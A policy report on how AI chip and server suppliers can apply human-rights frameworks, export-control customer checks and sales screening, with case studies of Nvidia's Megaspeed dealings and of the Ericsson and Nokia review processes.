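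Questions about who buys the chips should go to the chip designer and its distributors. A foundry such as TSMC is literally a "semiconductor manufacturer," but it has little reason to know where finished chips go.

### How the other frameworks compare

Some of the main alternatives cover what customers do with hardware, but outsiders audit only the ones that don't cover it.

| Framework | Does it address hardware suppliers? | Does it cover customers' use of hardware? | Who checks? | Who has adopted it? |
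|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI guidance | Yes, by name | Yes | Contact points hear complaints, but nobody audits | Governments back it; companies do not formally sign up |
| UN Guiding Principles | Yes, as they do all companies | Yes | Nobody | Companies that cite them in their own policies, including Cisco and Intel |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Mainly as a source of risk to others | No | Nobody | No official register |
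| ISO/IEC 42001 | Only if they build, provide or use AI systems | No | Certification bodies | Certified companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Only if they work on advanced AI systems | No | Nobody; the OECD publishes reports unverified | Companies that file reports, including Microsoft and Fujitsu |
| Responsible Business Alliance code | Yes, as electronics companies | No | Auditors visit factories | Alliance members, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cisco |

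A supplier that follows either the UN Guiding Principles or the OECD guidance does most of what the other requires. The Principles are short and general, so a chip distributor would have to work out for itself what they mean for a server order. In 2019 the UN human rights office set up its B-Tech project, which advises technology companies on such questions but does not inspect them. The project's paper on end use is relevant to any seller, and its 2023 taxonomy of the human rights risks of generative AI could help a supplier decide what to ask customers about.

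The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (work out what an AI system is for and whom it might affect), measure (test the system) and manage (act on the results). This works well for a company with an AI system to test, but a chip company selling accelerators has no such system. It appears in the framework mostly as a third party whose products might cause problems for a developer. One item calls for policies on third-party risks, and a NIST table matches it to the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 on suppliers and on dividing up responsibilities. A chip company may therefore first encounter both frameworks through a customer's questionnaire.

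NIST and the OECD also differ in what a company may do about a risk. The OECD notes that NIST's options include transferring or accepting it. A company can reasonably accept a risk to its own profits, but if a server maker accepts the risk that a buyer will use its machines to persecute people, it does so on those people's behalf. NIST does ask companies to consider harm to people and society, but a supplier that uses its framework should not treat such harm as an ordinary business risk.

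ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is attractive because companies can be certified to it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists three roles in which a company can seek certification: as a producer that designs and trains models, a provider that offers AI systems to others, or a user. Selling chips is not one of these roles, but a chipmaker could still get a certificate for a chatbot that answers its employees' questions. An investor who read the certificate quickly might assume that it covered the chips.

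The standard's controls on third parties and customers aim to make clear who is accountable for what, as Edwards (2024), in *ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.10 Explained*, describes. There are three of them:

- On responsibilities, a company that supplies an AI system should develop it responsibly and give the recipient the necessary documentation, according to Aviso Consultancy's *Allocating responsibilities*.
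- On suppliers, the company needs a process to make sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI.
- On customers, the company has to take their expectations and needs into account. It may notice a risk in how they use its AI product and warn them, for example by explaining what the product cannot do reliably.

The clause on customers is mainly meant to make sure they are served well. It does not require a company to find out whether a customer is a danger to other people, so it is less relevant to a hardware supplier than it sounds. A company can also leave out controls if it justifies the omission, so anyone relying on a certificate should read its scope and the list of controls that the company applied. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate that covered four AI services, including one that transcribes speech, but not the chips that Amazon designs.

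The G7 countries published the Hiroshima code in 2023 for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Its 11 actions cover matters such as risk assessment and sharing information about incidents, and companies can report publicly on how they carry them out. In May 2026 the OECD (2026), which runs the reporting scheme, extended the scheme from developers of large models to a wider range of developers and deployers. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes it as open to organisations across the AI value chain, but the questions still follow the code. For example, a switch maker would have little to report on content authentication and provenance (showing where a picture or text came from), which is one of the seven themes listed in the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

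At the May launch, the OECD announced that more than 50 companies had pledged to report. By 19 November, it had published 35 reports for 2026, compared with 25 in 2025. Its list includes OpenAI, Microsoft and a Korean preparatory school. Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi, which sell hardware but also develop AI systems, have filed too. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Cisco and Arista are not on the list. Nvidia's absence is the most notable, because it releases models and so is the kind of company the code is for. The OECD does not review or verify what companies submit, so a report is not proof of good practice.

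The Responsible Business Alliance is an association of electronics companies and others that sell or use electronics. Its code covers working conditions, health and safety, the environment and business ethics. Members must apply it to their own operations and require their direct suppliers to do the same, and the Alliance runs a factory audit programme. Hardware companies have adopted this code more widely than the other frameworks compared here. The code addresses how factories make servers, including whether workers are free to leave, but not how buyers use them, for example to track dissidents.

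### Criticism from OECD Watch

OECD Watch, an international network of civil society groups, spent two years pressing for stronger guidance. It praises the six steps, the inclusion of companies that supply or use AI as well as those that build it, and the attention to people AI might harm. It also finds three main gaps: the OECD does not list the wide range of harms AI can cause, does not identify governments as users and possible misusers of AI, and only hints at the weaknesses of other standards.

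The OECD answers the first criticism in the guidance itself, which describes its approach as "risk-agnostic" so that the text will "remain evergreen". This is a good argument for not listing technical fixes. Nvidia's 2025 advice on error-correcting memory, for example, needed another look within about a year. It is a weaker argument for not listing harms, because some, such as governments' persecution of minorities, long predate AI and are unlikely to end soon. Companies may check only for the harms on a list, but a short list of severe harms, marked as incomplete, would probably have been more useful than none.

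The guidance covers more than the criticism suggests. It lists high-risk uses from other frameworks in a box, including predictive policing, border control and weapons development. It mentions police and intelligence agencies as types of user to consider, and advises companies to consider staying out of places where they cannot respect human rights. But the advice on government users is in the parts for companies that develop or deploy AI, so a server maker with an order from a repressive police force has to work out how it applies to hardware.

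The OECD's own tables give good support to OECD Watch's third point. They match each of the six steps to provisions in other frameworks, and the table for step 6, on remedy, has no entry for NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or the Hiroshima code. The introduction says that other frameworks deal less fully with remedy and with consulting the people affected, but it does not name those frameworks. A supplier with an ISO certificate could easily read the guidance without realising that it still needs a way to hear from people its customers have harmed.

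The OECD has promised an online tool with use cases and updates on new frameworks, which could fill some of these gaps without changing the text. OECD Watch wants the tool to focus on the main risks and types of company. A worked example about selling a computing cluster would help.

### Which framework suits which firm

A supplier can choose a framework for each thing it does. For sales, it should follow the OECD guidance. If it also builds AI models or puts AI into its products, it can add NIST's framework as a working method, or ISO/IEC 42001 if customers want a certificate. The Responsible Business Alliance code is for factories. These other frameworks can't replace the OECD guidance because they don't cover what buyers do with the hardware.

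A chip designer that also releases models needs the most frameworks. It should apply the OECD's six steps to the whole company, NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 to the models, and the Alliance code to manufacturing. It should also file a Hiroshima report, which lets outsiders compare its models with those of other developers. Nvidia must also keep its promises in the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six companies signed in September 2026.

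The extra work may be smaller than it looks. The French organisation CeSIA compared the Hiroshima questions with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly. A designer that already complies in Europe can therefore reuse much of its evidence. However, the two frameworks use "deploy" differently. A chip designer that makes its model available is deploying it in the OECD's terms, but the AI Act calls that company a provider and uses "deployer" for a company that uses a model.

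The greater risk for this designer is spending nearly all its effort on the models, which can be tested and certified. Giving one manager the power to put a chip order on hold might prevent more harm than earning a second certificate.

A switch maker that develops no AI models would leave most of a Hiroshima report blank, and can manage with the OECD guidance for sales and the Alliance code for production. It should concentrate on large orders for AI clusters and any project its engineers customise, and spend little time on the thousands of ordinary office networks it supplies. ISO/IEC 42001 is relevant only to any software it sells that uses AI, for example to predict network faults.

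The distributor needs the OECD guidance too, because the OECD names semiconductor distributors. The Alliance code matters much less unless the distributor also assembles servers, and it can ignore ISO/IEC 42001 unless it sells or uses AI systems itself. A small distributor does not need a large department for this, and the OECD encourages small firms to pool resources and larger ones to support them. A distributor could ask each manufacturer which customers it worries about and which questions it wants answered, then give every new buyer the same short questionnaire. The distributor may be the only company in the chain that speaks to the buyer, so the answers it collects could be more useful than the manufacturer's entire policy.

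## Checking buyers and tracing where the hardware goes

Frameworks such as the OECD's let a company decide how closely to check a buyer, but export law gives it less choice. A supplier that ships AI chips to a forbidden buyer can be fined even for an honest mistake, and anyone who wilfully breaks US export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years. The US rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so they bind companies outside the United States.

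To comply, suppliers carry out know-your-customer checks, which establish who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. The main purpose is to prevent diversion.

### What needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, and of servers that contain them, since October 2022. The latest changes came in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence, meaning permission for a particular export, in any of these cases:

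- The hardware is going to China or another country that BIS treats as a security concern.
- The hardware is going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion. Sales to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- The buyer may be anywhere, but its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
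- The supplier knows that a data centre, in any country, will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country.

Other rules require a licence for sales to companies on the Entity List, a US government list of foreign parties it considers a threat. They also require a licence for uses connected with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

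A chip in a Chinese data centre may be there lawfully, because BIS can license exports to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set conditions for these licences in January. A company may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The company that receives the chips must also screen its own customers, so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely. BIS approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to news reports cited by Kenyon (2026) in *For Compliance Teams*.

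The rules change often, so a supplier's checks can quickly go out of date. In January 2025 BIS published a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. Four months later it announced it would not enforce the scheme, but it did not formally withdraw the scheme until November 2026.

### What counts as knowledge

Licence requirements based on the destination or the location of the buyer's headquarters apply regardless of what the supplier knows. The requirement for data centres that serve restricted companies applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of that use. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable. The authorities can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

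Suppose a sales manager hears that the last three deliveries to a customer in Thailand went on to Hong Kong within days, and tells the team not to mention it in emails. The manager would probably have "knowledge", in the legal sense, that the next delivery will go the same way, even without being certain of it.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns companies not to "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. It lists 11 red flags for advanced chips and seven checks that companies should make, especially on new customers. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the guidance refers specifically to cloud providers outside the United States, whereas earlier rules and guidance mentioned only American ones. The guidance is not itself a regulation, and a red flag does not prove that a buyer is dishonest, but a supplier that shipped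 despite a published warning sign would struggle to persuade a court that it suspected nothing.

### Who the buyer is and who owns it

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia orders 2,000 servers with eight AI chips each. The supplier's first job is to confirm that the company exists and does business at the address it gave. A copy of the business licence and an extract from the official company register are a reasonable start, and the supplier should get the extract directly from the register.

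Several of BIS's red flags concern the buyer's identity. The buyer may have little or no presence online, or its English website may differ suspiciously from the version in another language. It may give only a residential address for an order far too large for personal use, or an address that belongs to a law firm, a virtual office or a shipping company. It is also a red flag if the buyer shares an address with a company on a US sanctions or export list, or has an address in a country to which exports require a licence.

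BIS also lists as red flags a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022 and one whose purchases rose sharply afterwards. The idea is that a smuggler might set up a company once the controls made smuggling profitable. But the AI boom began at about the same time, and many honest cloud companies are also new. A supplier that rejected them all would lose much of its market, so a recent founding date is better used as a reason to check the customer more closely.

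Ownership takes more work to check. If a form asks, "Is your company headquartered in China?", the Malaysian company could truthfully tick "no" even if the company that owns its parent is in Shanghai. The supplier needs to know who owns each company in the chain, up to the ultimate parent, and where that parent is run from. It should also ask who is paying. At the average price of nearly $170,200 for a server with GPUs, the order would cost about $340 million, which is a lot for a two-year-old company with few customers. A loan agreement with a known bank would be good evidence of where the money is coming from.

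Control can also differ from ownership. Kenyon relays a CBS News report that Nvidia sells its most advanced chips to ostensibly American companies that Chinese entities control. Such companies matter more under the November rule because it exempts buyers with American headquarters. A supplier that wants to rely on the exemption should therefore find out where the buyer's head office is, who appoints its directors and who will use most of the computing power.

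Another rule would extend many restrictions to companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List and certain other lists. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until 10 January 2027. Suppliers would be wise to record the ownership stakes in their customers now, because it would be hard to work these out for thousands of customers at short notice.

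Foundries have to check chip designers in a similar way. BIS presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the designer has approved status or the foundry can show otherwise. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is. A foundry therefore has to look into who owns its customer.

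### What the hardware is for and where it will run

BIS recommends that suppliers obtain a signed certificate in which the buyer names the end user, describes the intended use, and promises not to pass the hardware on for military-intelligence or weapons purposes. Refusing to sign is a red flag, and a false statement is evidence against the buyer. But smugglers are willing to sign false certificates, so the supplier has to check the answers against information the buyer doesn't control.

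A seller can easily check whether an order fits the buyer's line of business. In November 2025 US prosecutors charged four people over a scheme to send Nvidia chips to China, including 400 A100s that they allegedly exported through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the prosecutors, the group bought the chips through a Florida estate agency that had never handled a property deal. A seller that looked up the company would have had reason to ask why an estate agency wanted the chips.

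Electrical power is a better test for a large order, because it is hard to fake. If each of the Malaysian company's servers draws about 10 kilowatts, 2,000 of them need 20 megawatts (MW). Cooling and other equipment might add 30%, bringing the total to 26 MW. But the company's declared site has a supply of only 5 MW, which would run about 380 servers with cooling, or 500 if no power went to cooling. At least 1,500 servers, containing 12,000 AI chips, could not run there.

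This matches one of BIS's red flags, a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space for the hardware. The explanation may be innocent. The company might be expanding the building or have left a second site off the form. The supplier should ask for documents that a third party can confirm, such as a signed agreement with the electricity company that gives a date and a capacity, and contracts for transformers and chillers. If these are in order, the supplier can ship about 380 servers now and the rest when the extra power is available. A promise to find more power later would not justify shipping all 2,000.

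BIS recommends extra scrutiny for data centres that can run more than 10 MW of advanced servers, because they could be used to train large models for restricted customers. A supplier that applied this threshold mechanically would scrutinise the 5 MW site less, even though its mismatch with the order makes it more suspicious than many larger sites.

Too little power at a site is stronger evidence against an order than enough power is in its favour. A site with 26 MW may already be full of other machines, or the buyer may have shown the same empty hall to several suppliers. The supplier should ask the site's operator how much capacity is free and whether the buyer has reserved it. BIS suggests getting a written statement from the data centre that it has authorised the end user to operate there.

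### Resellers and the shipment

Each server builder or distributor that handles the chips after they leave the manufacturer makes it easier to lose track of the final buyer. The Ukrainian civilians who sued chip companies in Texas alleged that the companies failed to keep track of who ended up with their chips.

BIS suggests asking whether a customer will use the goods, hold them in stock, resell them or rent out access to them. If the customer plans to resell, the form should name the next buyer and give its address. "For stock" is a weak answer for advanced AI servers, because the manufacturer cannot yet check who will buy them. It could refuse to release controlled hardware until the distributor names an end user. It could then contact that end user using details it has found independently, since a phone number on the distributor's form might lead to someone working with the distributor.

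The customer should also promise to comply with US export rules and to impose the same terms on anyone it sells to. The promise helps the supplier act after a breach, but it doesn't show where the servers are.

Shipping papers can show warning signs that the order did not. One is a freight forwarder, mail centre or bank listed as the final recipient, since none of these normally needs large numbers of AI servers. Another is an unknown installation address. For the Malaysian order, the supplier could choose the carrier itself and require delivery to the declared data centre, not a warehouse near the port, with a signature from the site's operator.

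Suppliers should record the serial numbers that chips report electronically, as well as those on the packaging, because labels can be replaced. In October 2025, the owner of a Texas company pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said that workers in a related operation had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand before the chips were due to leave the country.

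### Installation and later visits

BIS describes visits to the data centre as good practice and accepts independent certified auditors as an alternative. The best time for a first visit is during installation, when the supplier's engineers may be there anyway. They can see the machines running and check the serial numbers against the shipping records.

An inspector can check a random sample instead of all 2,000 servers. If the buyer has secretly sold 10% of them and the inspector asks to see 30 machines, chosen at random by serial number, the chance that all 30 are there is about 0.9³⁰, or 4%. If the buyer has sold only 1%, the chance is about 0.99³⁰, or 74%, so the inspector would probably miss the fraud. A larger sample makes detection more likely, but sampling doesn't work if the buyer chooses which machines to show.

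Inspectors also need to check that the machines are genuine. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which had bought about $2.5 billion of them. The group allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy inspectors. The method is plausible, and an inspector who only counts boxes or metal cases would not detect it. Inspectors should have staff switch on the selected servers, then verify the chips' identities electronically.

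An inspection can show only where the hardware was that day. Suppliers can learn more from later visits and from requests for repairs or software updates, for instance if a server meant for Malaysia needs a spare part in Shenzhen. Chips that report their own location could provide some of the missing information between visits.

Support staff also need to know the rules. Under BIS's guidance, an American engineer may need a licence to service even a lawfully sold cluster if the engineer knows that the work may help train a model for a Chinese company and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

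### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, are now the most prominent test of these checks. US investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting advanced chips to China. Both companies deny wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying that Megaspeed's staff "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". The boxes held servers that nobody had unpacked. Huang said Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-ship list because of the refusal.

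Nvidia was right to stop selling to a customer that blocked an inspection, because the refusal left it no way to check on the hardware. Refusing to open a box does not show that its contents went to China, and servers that are not yet in use may be waiting for power or cooling.

It is less clear what Nvidia had checked before then, or whether the inspection was the only reason for the decision. *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China* (Gioino, 2026) cites a government timeline showing that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in the month before it stopped selling to the company. Nvidia stresses that Megaspeed was not on the Entity List and that Nvidia had received no "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. That supports Nvidia's claim that it acted voluntarily,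 but it does not settle whether Nvidia had legal knowledge of any diversion, since a supplier can learn from its own staff, without a letter, that diversion is highly probable.

Huang's public position changed that week. In a statement prepared for a closed interview with two House committees on 1 December, he said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Representative Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China through diversion. Two days later, Huang told the Senate that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He was speaking about smuggling in general and did not concede that Megaspeed was responsible. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying in earlier denials, he replied that he had said what he believed. According to The Straits Times, he also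 said he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting chips.

Huang's main defence, as Mollman reports it, is that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that it thought was passing them on to China or would do so. This describes his belief about what the company believed. The legal test also covers cases where people at the company recognised a high probability that chips were being or would be passed on, or chose not to look into it. Investigators will need the sales and compliance teams' records to apply that test.

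Huang may not be the best witness on those records. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority said he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what due diligence it had done, or why it stopped selling. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that the committees counted "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. A chief executive can't remember every customer, and a count of phrases does not prove evasion. But he reportedly could not tell the House why Nvidia ended the sales, and two days later he gave the Senate a reason. Nvidia could answer many of these questions by publishing its dated records of the checks on Megaspeed.

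The senators' accusations went further than the evidence made public so far. In her opening statement, Warren accused Huang of spending years raising profits "by putting America's national security at risk" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said national security had been jeopardised and promised to find out "who knew what and when they knew it". Senators also raised the possibility of subpoenaing Nvidia board members, although President Trump has publicly supported Huang (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

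The government's conduct is also in question. Meeks wants to know why the administration did not share its concerns with Nvidia, and Scott has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records and asked for a list of its "is informed" letters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. Scott's committee has authorised a subpoena if Lutnick does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. When BIS (2026) announced its November rule on remote access, it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, even though BIS is the agency in charge of export controls.

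The affair also involves a conflict of interest, because Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive who is not related to him. US officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, an allegation Beijing calls baseless. He says he never gave her confidential information. Even if that is true, a supplier can't easily show that it judged a customer impartially when its chief executive has a hidden personal tie to that customer. He should have declared the relationship and left decisions about Megaspeed to others.

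Huang also confirmed that Nvidia gave $25 million to President Trump's ballroom project. The gift came a couple of months before the administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. A company that depends on the government for licences invites suspicion by making such gifts, though the timing does not prove a connection.

Nobody has yet proved in public whether Megaspeed diverted chips, how many it diverted if it did, or whether anyone at Nvidia knew. The inspection is the useful evidence for other suppliers, because Nvidia apparently learned more from a few boxes it couldn't open than from whatever Megaspeed had declared beforehand.

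### How much hardware gets through

Prosecutions give only a minimum for the number of chips smuggled, because they leave out smugglers who aren't caught. The $160 million in the Texas case would buy a little over 5,000 chips at $30,000 each, and the Florida case involved hundreds.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the think tank CNAS in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they worked from public reports of smuggling and had to judge how much had gone unreported. In July 2025, the *Financial Times* concluded from sales contracts, company filings and interviews that at least $1 billion of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. This narrower method is closer to a count, but it would miss any sale that left no document or witness.

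If the middle estimate is right and most of the chips were about as powerful as an H100, the chips smuggled in a year would have been enough for a cluster larger than Colossus 1 was in September 2024, but would make up less than 1% of the world's AI compute in May 2026. BIS approved more than six times as many chips for Chinese companies in the six months to May 2026, although the periods differ and approval does not guarantee delivery. Tighter checks on smuggling can therefore achieve only part of the controls' purpose, and licensing decisions may matter more.

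### Rented computing power

A company that can't buy chips may be able to rent them. Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting restricted chips to a Chinese company over the internet. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power this way was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

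Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a remedy in 2023, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Under their scheme, the government would set a threshold for the amount of computing power needed to train the most advanced models. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, while most small customers would notice no difference. Egan and Heim wanted to close the gap in export controls and give the government early warning of potentially dangerous models, whoever was building them.

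The Commerce Department proposed something similar in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a very large model. A year later, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

The November 2026 rule adopts the part of the idea that deals with China. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units. The threshold is about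 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. If the 2,000 servers in the Malaysian order contained eight H100s each, the buyer would reach the threshold by renting about 95 of them, less than 5% of the order, to a Chinese company.

Operators can't avoid the threshold just by spreading the work over several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share resources over a network, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also applies when a data centre's customers change. If the Malaysian company serves only local banks at first and signs a large Chinese customer two years later, it will need a licence then. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

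This means a chip supplier's checks also have to cover its customers' customers. It is already a red flag if a cloud company can't confirm that none of its users are headquartered in China. A signed statement confirming this is easy to get, but it covers only the day of signing. It would be better for the supplier to review how the cloud company verifies its tenants, and to require the company to report any new tenant that would take it over the threshold. The supplier can do both without seeing the tenants' data.

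The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, will be hard to police. BIS exempts these systems because it does not consider them the same threat. A social media company could rent chips to recommend videos and use them at night to train a language model. The cloud operator might see that the pattern of use had changed but might not know why, particularly if the company uses confidential computing.

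The rule may still change, since BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be important issues. It also considers some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal open to challenge, so companies that relied on the old advice may dispute them.

The rule has a lower threshold than Egan and Heim's proposal but covers fewer customers. A cluster of 760 H100s, running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, would take about ten years to complete the 10²⁶ operations at which California's law on large models starts to apply. A Chinese company renting that many chips would have far too few to train a leading model, yet its supplier may need a licence. If a Canadian company rented 50,000 chips from the same data centre, the rule would not require anyone to ask what they were for.

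Suppose the Malaysian order is entirely honest. The owners are a pension fund and two local banks, the extra power arrives on time, and all 2,000 servers are running where they should be. The main tenant is the Canadian company, which is training a model to run power stations without supervision and has barely tested it. The supplier could have complete records of who bought the servers and where they are, and still know nothing about how the model behaves.

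## Screening sales for harmful use and acting after delivery

A sale can pass every identity and export check and still help someone do serious harm, so a supplier needs a separate review of what the buyer will do with the hardware and who could get hurt. Makers of telephone network equipment are the best precedent, because they have had to consider for many years whether governments would use their products to spy on people.

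### Which sales to flag

The OECD suggests an escalation system that flags potentially high-risk sales without slowing down the rest. The supplier sets the criteria in advance, and nobody can approve a flagged sale until someone has looked into it further. The OECD says a company can build this system into its existing export checks, which should suit a hardware distributor, whose customers already fill in a form about ownership and end use.

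The criteria should be facts that a salesperson can see. For example, the supplier could flag any order where:

- the end user is a police force, border agency or intelligence service;
- the customer wants help in tuning a system to recognise or track people;
- a credible report has linked the customer to abuses;
- the order is large enough to train a leading AI model.

"Possible human rights concerns" would be a poor criterion, because two salespeople could apply it to the same order and disagree.

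Sales staff also need training and a reason to use the system, since commission rewards them for closing deals. The OECD recommends including responsible conduct in the incentives of sales teams and outside sales partners. A supplier could hold back commission until the review is over, and still pay part of it if the sale is refused because of a concern the salesperson raised.

Contracts with distributors should include the same requirements. The OECD also suggests training distributors and giving them a way to report risks. For example, if a distributor's engineer goes to install servers for a customer listed as a university and finds interior ministry staff in the building, the engineer should know whom to call at the manufacturer.

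If a flagged customer develops AI, the OECD suggests asking, among other things, how it ranks its risks, what its timetable is for reducing them, how it tracks the results and what it does for people it has harmed. A chip supplier could ask for specifics, such as which dangerous abilities the developer tested its last model for, what result would have stopped the release, and when any missing safeguards will be ready. If the developer says this information is confidential, the OECD suggests a non-disclosure agreement or disclosure to a trusted industry body.

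### How Ericsson screens sales

Ericsson, the Swedish maker of mobile networks, calls its review the Sensitive Business process. According to Ericsson's annual report for 2025, the company screens all sales opportunities, and specialists assess the risks it finds using four parameters:

- **Portfolio:** how much personal information the product may process, and how people will access and store it.
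- **Purpose:** what the customer intends to do with it, and in what setting.
- **Customer:** what kind of organisation the customer is and who owns it.
- **Country:** the country's record on privacy, free expression, conflict and the rule of law.

The specialists then recommend going ahead, going ahead with measures to reduce the risk, or not pursuing the sale.

| Recommendation | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
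|---|---|---|---|
| No measures needed | 252 | 266 | 316 |
| Measures needed | 636 | 813 | 922 |
| Advised against | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 895 | 1,081 | 1,244 |

The 2025 cases, around five per working day, covered about 22% of the commercial engagements that Ericsson proposed to customers, so the process isn't limited to a few notorious buyers. The specialists attached conditions to 74% of the cases and advised against 0.5%. The totals don't show why they advised against so few. Salespeople may not bring hopeless deals, conditions may solve most problems, or reviewers may be reluctant to say no.

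Approval with conditions can mean refusing the most dangerous part of an order. In one example from the report, a phone company wanted a new network with added functions for collecting, correlating and storing subscribers' data so that the authorities could access it. The specialists recommended offering the network without those functions. In a low-risk country, they recommended connecting Ericsson's equipment to a law-enforcement product only if access required a valid warrant. They advised against adding a public-security communications function to a network in a politically unstable country because they found no feasible way to reduce the risk.

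The main weakness of Ericsson's process is that the sales organisation decides whether to follow the advice, although particularly sensitive cases may go to a risk committee. In 2021, sales units instead had to get approval before proceeding and had to put any contractual conditions into the customer's contract. Ericsson has since renamed the "rejected" outcome "advised against". It says it monitors whether staff follow the recommendations, but its table of cases does not show how often they do. The people who benefit from a sale shouldn't make the final decision on whether it is too dangerous, so other suppliers would do better to copy the 2021 rule.

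### Nokia's checks and outside assessment

Nokia, Ericsson's Finnish rival, also sells network equipment to AI and cloud companies. Its human rights review is a mandatory part of sales approval, and a council of senior leaders can approve or deny difficult cases. Nokia (2026) says these decisions depend on human rights risk, not commercial considerations. Nokia also asks its product developers to complete a human rights questionnaire, so it can find some risks before there is a customer.

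Under its human rights policy, Nokia sells phone companies the standard functions they need when the law requires them to allow interception, but it does not sell any technology for storing or analysing the intercepted data (Nokia, 2025).

Nokia's web page *Human rights* describes five cases but does not say how many sales Nokia reviewed or refused in total. In one, a government in an extreme-risk country wanted a closed private network with an enhanced surveillance feature. Nokia checked whether the network could connect to public ones, limited its use by contract and required a new review if anything material changed. In another, Nokia redesigned a product to remove a sensitive capability from the standard version. Customers now have to ask for that capability, which gives Nokia a chance to find out why they want it.

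Nokia's policy requires a senior-level review of sales in countries that independent experts consider high-risk. But in one case, Nokia sold standard mobile equipment to a phone company in an extreme-risk country after only an initial screening. The case is undated and may be older than the policy, or Nokia may use different country lists for the initial screening and the senior-level review.

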